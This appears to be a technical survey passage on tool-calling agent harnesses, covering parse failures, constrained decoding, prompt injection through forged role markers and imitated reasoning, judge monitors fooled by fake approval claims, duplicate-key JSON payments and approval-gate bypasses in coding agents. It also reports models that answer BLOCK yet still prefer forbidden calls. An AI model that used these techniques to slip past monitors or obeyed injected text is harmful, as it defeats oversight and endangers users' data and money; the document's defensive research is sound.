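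A model can also judge an action to be wrong and still choose it. In Cartagena's tests of six frontier models, described earlier, refusals in the text appeared alongside harmful tool calls. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open models (Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B). Each test scenario described a simulated workspace with a task, some facts, a policy and a set of tools. In one version, the model judged a proposed action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chose the next action from several candidate tool calls. In the main scenarios, the proposed action would work but the policy forbade it.

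The models did not carry out any calls. The researchers measured their preferences with a margin:

m(x) = ℓ(t | x) − log Σ exp ℓ(a | x), summed over every alternative a

Here x is the prompt, t is the forbidden call, and ℓ is the log probability of a call, adjusted for its length. A higher margin means a stronger preference for the forbidden call. In 60 scenarios of types held back for testing, Qwen correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the forbidden call in 16 cases, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60. These figures do not show how often an agent would make such calls, since the researchers supplied the options. The models also answered the two questions separately, so they did not have their own verdict in their context when they chose.

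Chen and colleagues tested whether the models had lost track of the policy by the time they chose an action. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to distinguish permitted from forbidden actions while the model was judging them, then applied it while the model was choosing. On unfamiliar types of scenario, its AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, so 0.5 would be guessing. The scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of many layers, but they suggest that the activations still contained information about which actions were permitted.

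The researchers altered the activations in a direction that reliably pushed the verdict towards BLOCK, but this had little effect on the choice of action. The effect was 1.0% to 3.6% as large as that of a direction derived from the choice itself, and for Gemma it went the wrong way. Writing a BLOCK verdict into the prompt worked much better and shifted all three models away from the forbidden call.

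A developer who has the assistant judge its own actions therefore needs to ensure that the verdict affects which calls run. The harness can add the verdict to the prompt or refuse to run any call the model has marked BLOCK, but only refusal is certain to stop the call. In tests with injected instructions, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) that existing safety filters blocked fewer than 37.26% of the attacks they detected.

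### Retry, repair, default or halt

The table applies four rules for ⊥ to the hypothetical assistant from earlier, which uses the exact-match parser. All of the assistant's unparseable text was about listing files.

| Response to ⊥ | List | Delete | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, or do nothing this turn | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| List files by default | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Repair the text | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
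| Retry until the text parses | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |

Retrying makes deletion more likely, even though none of the failed texts mentioned it. If every attempt uses the same prompt and is independent of the others, unlimited retries give

π′(a | h) = π(a | h) / (1 − π(⊥ | h))

so the probability of every valid action grows by the same factor. The formula no longer applies if the harness adds an error message to the prompt, since the model then responds to a different history.

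A retry is safe if the failed attempt had no effect. This is true of text that never parsed, but it may not be true of a call that timed out. For example, a bank may have made a payment but the confirmation was lost, so a retry would pay twice. Frameworks make retrying easy. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance.

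Developers who rely on retries also assume that the model made the mistake. Yang and colleagues examined 426 shell calls that failed with a parsing error and found that 306 had been correct until other software altered them. The error messages always gave the agent's text as the cause. Agents recovered from 162 of the 306 failures by retrying, gave up on 30 after retries, and never retried the other 114.

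A developer also cannot assume that other safeguards still work while a harness retries. *Token Budgets* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.3-70B sometimes put an unmatched brace in its calls, and none of the ten runs finished. The framework ran out of retries and stopped with an error before reaching its step limit, so the limit did not control spending.

Repair is safe when the text has only one plausible reading. For example, "search:2" can be changed to "functions.search:2" because nothing else about the call is in doubt. Broader repairs are riskier. Wang and Sang applied a more tolerant extractor to 100 responses that the original parser had rejected. It recovered 97 well-formed calls, of which 92 passed the benchmark's check. For the other five, the repair would have replaced no action with a wrong one.

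Truncated text is especially dangerous to repair. If a model is generating a request to delete "drafts/march.docx" and reaches its token limit partway through the path, the output may end at `{"path": "drafts`. Adding the missing quotation mark and brace produces a valid request to delete the whole folder. Without the repair, the parser would have rejected the output, because a JSON object is invalid without its closing brace. Shell commands lack this protection, since the beginning of a valid command is often another valid command.

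A default action is safe if it is harmless in every state where the parser might fail. Even "do nothing" can fail this test, as "hold" does in the stock-trading task. Doing nothing is safe only in states from which no harm follows if the agent stops acting, and the agent's own actions can take it out of those states.

Doing nothing when a call fails to parse can cause harm. Suppose the assistant opens a folder of contracts to anyone with a link so that a client can download one, planning to close it ten minutes later. If the call to close the folder fails to parse, doing nothing leaves the contracts public. Similarly, if the assistant tries to cancel a duplicate payment scheduled for five o'clock and the call fails to parse, the payment goes out. A developer can often avoid the problem by choosing actions that undo themselves, such as a link that expires after ten minutes. Otherwise, the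 default response to a parse failure has to depend on what the agent has already started.

Halting means doing nothing for the rest of the run, so it also requires a state in N, or a person who can take over in time. It is usually the right response before sending an email or making a payment, where a short delay does little harm. The harness should also record what did not happen. Yang and colleagues built Intact, a tool that delivers commands by a route that the faulty software cannot alter. If no such route exists, Intact rejects the command and reports to the agent what did not run and why. The agent can then try something else, and it does not mistake the failure for success.

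### Constrained decoding

A developer can also prevent malformed output in the first place with constrained decoding, the technique behind Anthropic's strict tool use. The grammar it enforces is a formal description of every output that the parser accepts. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which repeats for every token:

1. The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary.
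2. A checker tests whether the text so far, followed by that token, could still become valid output.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that fails the test to zero. This is called masking.
4. It samples the next token from those that remain.

After `{"name": "`, for example, the office assistant's model could only continue with the beginning of a declared tool's name.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that if this procedure finishes, the output conforms to the grammar. If the model reaches its token limit first, the harness receives only the beginning of a valid call, so it still needs a rule for ⊥. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that the guarantee does not cover whether the output means the right thing.

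Masking also changes the probabilities of valid outputs. Suppose the model would write "list_files" with probability 0.38, "delete_drafts" with probability 0.02 and "delete_temp", a tool that does not exist, with probability 0.60. With an ordinary parser and unlimited retries, the assistant would delete the drafts with probability 0.02 / 0.40, or 0.05. With masking, the model still begins with "delete_" with probability 0.62, because a real tool starts that way. The mask then rules out "temp" and leaves only "drafts", so the assistant makes a well-formed call to delete the drafts with probability 0.62.

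The distortion occurs because the mask checks only whether a token can lead to a valid output, not how likely the model was to produce one from there. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which masking raises the probability of the string 00000 from 1/17 to 1/2. A model that picks five random bits would produce these numbers if the grammar accepted only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. The model gives all 17 strings equal probability, but half of its samples start with 0, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The paper proposes a correction that software can learn once for a grammar and reuse.

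A badly chosen grammar can remove actions that the agent needs. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reports that several models stopped calling tools when developers also required a final answer in JSON. The software applied the answer's grammar from the first token, so the models could not write the tag that opens a tool call. An office assistant with this fault could return a correctly formatted summary of a folder it had never listed. The researchers restored the calls by letting the model use its tools first and applying the grammar only to the final answer.

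The grammar may make the model decline less often, even when it allows the model to decline. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave small Qwen3 models a choice of ten tools or "None". For the smallest model in English, applying the grammar to a one-line answer raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. In other cases the grammar increased correct refusals, mostly by making unreadable answers readable. Lee concludes that the grammar repairs the output rather than the model's judgement.

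Constrained decoding can still prevent wrong actions that the grammar excludes. In one of Wang and Sang's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was supposed to call a single testing tool, but in 22 of 100 tasks it named a different function. Enforcing the schema reduced this to zero and raised the number of solved tasks from 44 to 61. The office assistant would benefit less, because it needs both the tool that lists files and the tool that deletes them.

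### Measured failure rates

Failure rates depend heavily on the model. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports that 70.8% of 78,295 tool calls by small open models failed. Llama-3.2-3B failed 81.6% of the time, often because the framework could not accept its calls. The larger Qwen3-14B failed 18.6% of the time, and its failed calls usually ran but returned an error or nothing useful. As models improve, format errors make up a smaller share of failures, and a better parser cannot fix the other kinds.

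The format of the call also matters, but no single format is best. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to the current version of the Berkeley benchmark, lists format sensitivity among the abilities the benchmark tests. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared two formats on this version, using 14 models. Average accuracy was 78.6% when the models wrote JSON calls and 77.0% when they wrote programs that called the tools, a difference well within the margin of error. The formats differed more on particular tasks. JSON did better when a task needed several calls at once (85.5% to 71.4%), largely because three OpenAI models encoded line breaks wrongly in their programs. Programs did better in a category that offered several realistic tools (83.0% to 73.1%).

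Johnson and Pain (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, found a much larger effect when they replaced JSON with plain language. Accuracy rose by 18.4 percentage points across ten models, and open models gained the most. Plain language may help models with little training on JSON calls, but a parser for it has to resolve more ambiguity.

The same model can also perform differently across providers. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent the same 4,000 requests to its own service and to other deployments of Kimi K2. It recorded whether each tool call matched the schema and how closely each deployment agreed with Moonshot's service on when to call a tool. The table gives some results for the September version of the model, tested in November 2025.

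| Deployment | Responses with tool calls | Calls that match the schema | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

Six of the 14 outside deployments had schema accuracy between 71% and 76%. Moonshot has an interest in the comparison because it sells access to the service used as the reference. The baseline for the agreement scores is 84%, the average rate at which repeated runs of Moonshot's own service agreed with the reference. It is below 100% because the model samples its answers.

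Groq's results show why a single failure rate can mislead. Every call matched the schema, yet Groq called tools at noticeably different times from Moonshot's service. Groq's support thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls* may partly explain the difference. In it, staff describe returning an error when the model's attempt to call a tool fails. Such an attempt would no longer count as a tool call, which would improve schema accuracy but reduce agreement with Moonshot's service. A developer who moves the office assistant to a new provider therefore has a new composed policy, even if the model's weights are identical. Any test or proof that covered the old policy needs repeating.

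## Hostile text that is mistaken for structure

An attacker can deliberately cause the kinds of failure that ordinary requests cause by accident. The invoice that diverts a payment, for example, may persuade the model by claiming that the supplier has changed banks. In that case the model correctly identifies the text as part of an invoice but acts on the false claim. The invoice may instead imitate part of the agent's format, so that the model or the software around it mistakes some of the invoice's text for something else. A model that is less likely to accept false claims helps against persuasion, but it helps less against imitation because the mistake can occur in a component that never evaluates content.

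| What the outside text passes for | Where the mistake happens | Result in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A role marker, which shows who is speaking | The tokenizer or the model | Part of the invoice appears to come from the employee |
| A delimiter, which ends quoted material | The model | The rest of the invoice no longer counts as quoted |
| A tool call | The parser | The model quotes the invoice, and the harness runs a call from the quotation |
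| Evidence of approval | The judge that checks actions | A forbidden payment looks authorised |

### One channel for instructions and data

Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how Signaling System 7 moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s, which made whistling useless. SQL injection also results from mixing data with control, because data entered by a user becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately.

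An LLM receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, as it did with the employee's request and the outside text in the invoice attack. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), current LLMs do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The model's output has the same weakness, because reasoning, quotations and tool calls can all appear in one text that the parser ψ has to separate.

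### Role markers that anyone can type

The tokenizer converts text into the numerical identifiers that the model reads. A chat template, the fixed format of a conversation, reserves some identifiers to mark where a user's message or a tool result begins and ends. Developers of open models publish the strings that stand for these identifiers. If the tokenizer treats a tool result like the template's own text, it converts any such string that an attacker has included into the reserved identifier. The model then receives the same marker that the harness uses to open a new turn.

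Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state what would rule this out. Let C be the set of reserved identifiers and E(t) the identifiers that the tokenizer produces from a text t. Nobody can forge a marker if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can choose

They audited the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models, and none met this condition by default. The usual remedy is a setting that encodes reserved strings as ordinary text, but it covers only tokens the developer has labelled "special". With the setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still failed, most often on the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. These failures are particularly serious for agents, which receive much of their untrusted text as tool results.

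Forged structure can make a persuasive attack much more successful. In *ChatInject* (2025), a persuasive dialogue hidden in a tool result succeeded in 13.8% of attacks on average, and in 45.6% when it also used the target model's chat template. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this kind of increase comes from the reserved identifiers. They built pairs of prompts with identical text. In one prompt the forged markers kept their reserved identifiers, and in the other the tokenizer broke them into ordinary word fragments. The fragments added tokens, so the researchers split other words in the first prompt until the token counts matched. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool. The table shows the results for 400 attacks per model that tried to trigger a harmful action.

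| Model | Success with reserved identifiers | Success with ordinary fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% |

Persuasion cannot explain the differences, because both prompts contain the same words. Qwen3-8B is the exception because it could still infer from the text that a new turn had apparently begun. Suppressing its reasoning reduced success with ordinary fragments to 35.8%.

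Yang, Jang and Lim propose processing the template and the content separately when building the prompt. The template inserts reserved identifiers directly. All other text goes through an encoder that has no table of reserved strings, so no text can produce a reserved identifier, and nobody has to list the dangerous spellings. Filters that delete reserved strings also stopped every forgery in the researchers' 16,415 variations, but they damage legitimate text, such as a file about chat templates that the employee wants help with. Models correctly answered 59.9% of questions about text containing markers with the new encoder, and 2.2% with a deleting filter.

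The guarantee covers identifiers, not the model's behaviour. With a bare task instruction, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time under the standard tokenizer and still 92.8% under the new one. This difference is small beside the large gaps that Zhan and colleagues found, because the injected instruction in this test already worked 62.5% of the time with no marker, which left less for a marker to add. The identifiers mattered more once the system message told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that warning cut the success rate of plain injections to 4.1%, while forged turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Removing the reserved identifiers lowered the rate for forged turns to 50.0%. In one case, the defence made forged system messages more successful, raising their rate from 46.9% to 68.0%.

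An attacker can also adapt. Zhan and colleagues searched for spellings that contain no reserved identifier, and the best came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the undefended attack. On three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly to the reserved ones.

### Text that only sounds like the user

Lookalikes work because models identify the speaker partly by style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, placed identical web text inside different role tags and trained probes to recognise the tags from a model's activations. Because the text was the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then labelled real user messages as tool results. In four open models, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text.

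They also tested forged reasoning, which is outside text written in the style of the model's own reasoning. In the test, text on a web page was meant to make an agent upload a file of secrets. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on all but one model, while forged reasoning succeeded in 56% to 70%. The models date from 2025, so current rates may differ. In two further tests, absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%), but rewording the forgeries in a different style cut success from 61% to 10%. The models therefore apparently mistook the text for their own thoughts rather than being convinced by it. A secure tokenizer does not prevent this, because the attack needs no reserved identifiers.

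### Parsers that run text as code

If the parser evaluates the model's output as code, outside text can cause code to run as well as select a wrong action. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), a security advisory, describes such a flaw in vLLM, a program for running open models. Its parser for Qwen3-Coder's tool calls interpreted arguments with Python's eval function, which runs text as code. Any logged-in user who could get the model to put code into an argument could therefore run that code on the server. The advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025), an earlier notice from August, links to vLLM's fix.

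Xinference, another program for serving models, had the same flaw in its Llama 3 parser. An attacker could exploit it without logging in, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-61539*, a record from Croatia's computer emergency team. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61539* reports that the developers fixed the flaw in version 2.7.0.

A check on tool calls would not have stopped either attack. The attacker's code runs during parsing, before there is a call to check. It also runs on the machine that serves the model, outside any sandbox around the agent's tools. The remedy is a parser that can only build data, such as numbers, strings and lists, and returns ⊥ for everything else. If the assistant quotes a payment call from an invoice, such a parser can still treat the quoted call as a real request.

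### Text that passes for approval

A gate is a monitor that must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect. Many gates rely on a judge, typically a model that reads a description of the proposed action and scores its risk. Ray models an adversary who alters that description. Let z be everything the judge sees. The adversary knows how the judge scores and where the threshold for blocking is, and may replace z with any z′ that satisfies

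d(z, z′) ≤ ρ

Here d measures the size of the change and ρ is the adversary's budget, such as a maximum number of inserted tokens. The executable action, its effect and the correct verdict stay the same. In the office assistant example, the call would still pay the attacker's account, but the judge would also read a note claiming that the employee had approved the payment.

Let η be the largest increase that such changes can cause, at any threshold, in the probability that the judge misses a violation. Suppose the developer has set the threshold using known violations, so that the judge misses a violation with probability at most δ/H at each of H steps. This assumes that the violations in deployment are statistically like the known ones. Without an attack, the probability that any violation gets through is at most δ. Under attack, the probability of a miss at each step is at most δ/H + η,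 and adding up the H steps gives

Pr( unsafe run ) ≤ min( 1, δ + Hη )

For δ = 0.05 and H = 10, the judge may miss a fraction 0.005 of violations at each step. If η = 0.002, the bound rises only to 0.07. If η = 0.2, the sum is 2.05, so the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The actual risk can also be high. If every step proposes a violation and the judge misses each one independently with the maximum probability of 0.205, at least one violation gets through with probability 1 − 0.795^10, or about 90%.

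The formula resembles the earlier p + Hε, but η is a worst case over the adversary's changes, whereas ε was an average over ordinary inputs. A developer who knows η can compensate by lowering the target for each step to δ/H − η. With η = 0.002, a target of 0.003 restores the overall bound of 0.05, though the gate will usually block more legitimate actions. Compensating this way requires a proof that η is below 0.005. Testing cannot provide that proof, because the increase in misses from any one attack gives only a lower bound on η.

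Ray also tested a single rewrite, a 16-token claim that an administrator had already given approval. Eleven judges scored 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions, with and without the claim. The claim raised the share of missed violations by 0.20 to 0.60 for eight judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Gemma-2-9B, for example, missed 23% of violations without the claim and 80% with it. The smallest of the eight increases is as large as the η that left no guarantee in the example. But the test used instruction strings, not executable calls, so it shows how the claim affects judges but not whether a harmful call would have run.

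Some checks can avoid the problem by ignoring prose. For example, no note can change the total that counts towards the daily payment limit. Where a judge is necessary, the harness can label the source of each piece of text. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases that differed only in their labels, which showed whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs, but one with 3 billion did so in only 15. Labels are therefore useful only if the judge takes them into account, and if attackers cannot forge them in outside text.

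### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

A model may obey hostile text despite all these defences, so a guarantee is stronger if it holds even then. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves such guarantees in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They cover agents that follow a fixed plan, which a trusted planner writes before the agent reads anything untrusted. During a run, a component called a runtime monitor allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content. The proofs assume that the attacker writes the untrusted content and chooses which parts of it the model obeys and when, so the guarantees hold whether hostile text persuades the model or confuses it.

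Security cannot simply mean that no private data ever leaves. An assistant that answers meeting requests discloses the calendar on purpose. Dongol instead compares the LLM agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. A leak consists of two runs with different secrets and the same attacker input, in which the attacker observes different things. The LLM agent is relatively secure if

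every leak between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ in the LLM agent is also a leak between σ₁ and σ₂ in the reference agent

The reference agent must start with the same private data, but the attacker may give it different input. Suppose an injected instruction makes the assistant send the calendar. This is acceptable because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send the same information. If the instruction also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent disclose the code.

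A fence is a monitor rule that withdraws tools. The main result is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if its first reading of untrusted content causes the monitor to permanently withdraw every tool that an injection can call. The proof matches the LLM agent with the reference agent step by step. When the LLM agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it with no visible effect, and the reference agent waits. At every other step, both agents do the same thing. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call, that the times at which the model obeys injections are fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

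A fence makes an assistant less useful, since an assistant that loses its email tool after reading a message cannot reply to that message. The definition does not cover this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that denied every call would also be relatively secure, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

Dongol also proves or refutes relative security for 25 small example agents, including some that need the user's approval. If the employee approves one use of the email tool, an injected call can use that approval first to send private data. Approving the exact message prevents this, because the monitor then allows only a call that sends that message. One leak remains if the attacker can observe timing. An injected attempt to send private data succeeds only if the data equals the approved message, so seeing the message go out early reveals the match.

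Spotlighting tries to separate instructions from data by marking untrusted text and asking the model not to obey it. It fails in the worst case because the model may obey the marked text anyway. A typed channel, which passes on only values of a fixed form, is stronger. If nothing that passes through it can act as an instruction, the agent is relatively secure under any plan and any monitor. But the values can still be wrong. For example, a component that extracts only an amount and an account number from an invoice may extract the attacker's account number.

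Typed values also do not prevent every leak. Systems such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans tool calls, tag private values so that a monitor can refuse to send them. In one of the study's examples, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on a tagged answer. Neither number is tagged as private, so both pass the check, but the choice between them reveals something about the private data. The study does not model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to prevent this kind of leak.

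The proofs also rely on the software around the model. They assume that the model can reach tools only through the monitor, which is false if a parser runs the model's text as code. They also assume that attackers cannot write to the source of the user's approvals, which is false if the harness accepts a claim of approval written in an invoice. The proofs do not cover payments that go to the wrong account but disclose nothing, or agents like the office assistant, whose model chooses every call during the task.

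## When the checker and the executor read one command differently

A parser differential occurs when two programs, such as a checker and an executor, read the same text as different instructions. Unlike the quoting errors described earlier, it can happen even if no software alters the text on the way.

Let w be the text of a request, C(w) the checker's reading of it, E(w) the executor's reading, and R the set of readings that the rules permit. The checker allows the request if C(w) belongs to R, but the outcome complies with the rules only if E(w) does. The check is reliable if

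C(w) = E(w) for every w that the checker allows

If the checker and the executor read a command differently, even a perfect rule gives no protection, because the checker applies it to an action that never happens. Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that each program may look free of bugs on its own, so testing them separately can miss the problem.

### A payment with two amounts

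Suppose the office assistant's model writes these arguments for a payment:

`{"payee": "Hill Paper", "amount": 50, "amount": 5000}`

Suppose a JSON command contains the name "amount" twice. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, recommends unique names but does not require them. It describes the behaviour of software that receives repeated names as "unpredictable". Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return every name and value pair.

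If the checker's library returns every pair and the checker uses the first amount, it reads €50 and allows the payment because that is under the daily limit of €500. If the bank's software keeps the last value, it pays €5,000. The firm can't fix this by tightening the rule. With a limit of €100, the checker would still read €50 and the bank would still pay €5,000.

Large numbers can cause the same problem without repetition. Under the standard, programs are expected to agree exactly only on whole numbers up to 2^53 − 1, which has 16 digits. Software that stores numbers in the common double-precision format reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. If an account number is written as a JSON number, a checker could therefore read an approved account number while the bank reads a different one.

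The developer can make the checker reject repeated names and oversized numbers. The checker can instead parse the request once and send the bank a new request built from the values it approved. The bank then receives the approved amount, but this may not be the intended amount, so rejection is the better choice for a payment.

### Language-theoretic security

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats a program's inputs as a language and examines how hard that language is to recognise. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, sets out three requirements: an explicit grammar should define the acceptable input, the grammar should be as simple as possible, and a dedicated parser should validate the whole input before the program uses any of it. The movement's website, LANGSEC, sums this up as "Full Recognition Before Processing!" A "shotgun parser" instead scatters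 its checks through the processing code, so the program may act on part of a bad input before it finds the fault.

Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that following LangSec's rules would have prevented 35 of them.

The simplicity of a command language determines whether anyone can confirm that two parsers agree. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011) that the security of programs that exchange data as text depends on equivalent parsers. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept the same texts if their languages are deterministic context-free, which means a parser can read them from left to right using a stack and without guessing. For more complex classes of language, no algorithm can do this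 in every case.

The payment example goes wrong even though JSON is close to the kind of language Sassaman and colleagues recommend, because two parsers can accept the same set of JSON texts and still extract different amounts from the same text. The specification therefore has to define what each valid text means as well as which texts are valid.

In a well-known case on Android phones, a verifier written in Java confirmed that an app package was genuine, and an installer written in C++ then unpacked it. Ali and Smith describe one of the bugs, in which both programs read a 16-bit length from the package, but the verifier treated it as a number that could be negative. A length of 65,533 became −3, so the verifier checked different bytes from those the installer extracted. An attacker could therefore install software that the verifier had never examined. According to Momot and colleagues,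 the remedy eventually included using the same parser for both jobs.

LangSec also conflicts with Postel's law, a long-standing internet principle that programmers should be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues object that liberal parsers work with more programs but behave less consistently. The tolerant parsers described earlier, which repair a model's malformed calls, carry the same risk if another program later reads the original text.

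A shell is far from the LangSec ideal because the meaning of a command depends on variables, on the files in a folder and on how each program interprets its arguments. Sassaman and colleagues suggest addressing a similar problem in database queries by defining a small, safe subset of the language and generating a parser for that subset alone.

### Three points of divergence in coding agents

Many coding agents have an approval gate that runs apparently safe commands automatically and asks the developer about the rest. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public security advisories about ways around such gates between July 2025 and October 2026. Li's formal definition covers any gate that parses a command and then hands the original string to a shell:

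δ(s) = rules( parse(s) )

Here s is the command string and δ(s) is the verdict (allow, ask or deny). If the verdict is "allow", the shell receives s, not parse(s), and interprets it from scratch. The gate may also choose the confinement κ(s), the sandbox in which the command runs.

Li counts a violation only if the gate allows s and Bash, the most common Linux shell, produces at least one effect that the policy forbids when it runs s without confinement. A string that merely looks dangerous does not count. The gate and Bash can read s differently at three points.

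| Point of divergence | What happens | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The checker and the shell disagree about where a command ends or which words it contains, and the gate allows it as a result | The checker finds one command, which lists "drafts", but the shell also finds one that deletes a contract |
| Utility (a program that the shell starts) | They agree on the words, but a permitted program's arguments, settings or output cause the forbidden effect | A program that normally only reads files overwrites a contract because one argument names an output file |
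| Confinement | The gate runs the command in a weaker sandbox than the user configured, and the configured one would have prevented the effect | The firm makes contracts read-only for the assistant, but the gate's approval switches this protection off |

Li's testing framework, ParseGap, gives each command to an agent's unmodified checker and separately runs the command in Bash inside an isolated container. It records which programs start and which files change, then compares these effects with the checker's verdict.

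Li tested eight coding agents in versions from November 2026 and traced their failures to 17 root causes. Seven are parser differentials, and five involve programs' arguments, settings or output. Two involve confinement or the classification of dangerous commands, one lets a user's rule override a failed check, and two are permissive defaults for unattended use.

The eight checkers each allowed between 9 and 47 of 55 harmful commands built entirely from permitted inspection programs. One agent allowed 20 despite having hand-written guards for 15 programs. Another agent's read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases when Li tested it alone. When Li added rules that allowed inspection programs, approving a command also switched off the sandbox, and 39 of the commands got through.

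Li then had two frontier models send test commands through the agents' normal interfaces. With restriction rules in force, the forbidden effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials. The gates stopped only four of the other ten, and the model declined to issue the command in six. The prompts asked for the commands directly, so the trials show that such violations can occur in complete products, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

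### From command to typed plan

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, runs the reading that it has checked. For the harmless command `ls drafts/*.docx`, which lists the Word files in "drafts", it works as follows:

1. It compiles the text once into a typed plan. This plan contains one command, with the program `ls` and an argument marked as a file-name pattern. ShellPlan supports only a strict subset of Bash. It escalates anything else, which means that it runs nothing and leaves the decision to the developer.
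2. It checks the plan. The policy must permit the program, and the arguments must fit a positive specification, which lists the acceptable options and how many arguments the program may receive. Under a read-only policy, the plan also must not send output to a file.
3. It replaces the pattern with the names of the matching files and checks the arguments again, because a file name can look like an option.
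4. It asks the operating system to start `ls` with those names as separate arguments. No shell receives any text, so a space or symbol in a file name cannot become another instruction.

A positive specification lists the options a program is allowed to use, so the checker escalates a dangerous option even if nobody thought of it. A list of forbidden options would let it through. Li found that running the checked plan was not enough without positive specifications. An earlier prototype without them still allowed 32 of the 55 harmful inspection commands.

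Some programs also take instructions from files. Git, the version-control program, can start other programs named in a project's settings, and an attacker may have written those settings. ShellPlan therefore inspects the settings before it runs Git and escalates if it finds any outside an approved list. ShellPlan never changes the sandbox, so its approval cannot weaken the protection the user configured.

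### The two theorems

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. One of them, the single-interpretation theorem, covers two cases. If a command does not compile, or the policy rejects the plan, ShellPlan starts none of the plan's commands and opens none of its output files. If the policy accepts the plan, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a command from that plan that has passed the run-time checks or one of a few fixed, read-only probes, such as a query about Git's settings. In both cases, no part of the text reaches a shell. Li proves the theorem by induction on the depth of the plan. A command nested inside another forms a smaller plan, so if the theorem holds for smaller plans, it also holds for the plan that contains them.

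The effect-containment theorem limits what an approved plan can do. It applies when every program in the plan has a specification, and it rests on two assumptions:

- Trusted base: the adversary controls only the text that the agent reads and the files in its workspace. Programs and settings elsewhere on the computer are trustworthy.
- Specified behaviour: if its arguments fit the specification, each program interprets its options as the specification does. It writes no files of its own apart from temporary sorting files and an index that Git refreshes, and it starts other programs only where trusted settings direct it to.

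The theorem then states that only the plan's own commands, the fixed probes, and helpers chosen by trusted settings can run. Apart from files those helpers write, only permitted output files and the two exceptions above can change.

The assumption that programs behave as specified also requires parsers to match. ShellPlan removes the shell's parsing step, but each program still parses its own arguments, and the theorem applies only if it parses them as specified. Li could test this thoroughly because the specifications cover only about 20 programs. A first round of tests found nine mismatches over whether an option takes the next word as its value. After corrections, a scan of 1,213 options found none.

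Neither theorem covers disclosure. Li's threat model excludes reading files outside the workspace, so an approved command may read a confidential contract there and put its text into the language model's context. The theorems also don't rule out mistakes in the program that implements the formal model. Reviews of two earlier versions found 14 security flaws, and the final version still has a known gap in its protection of Git's internal files when the policy allows writing.

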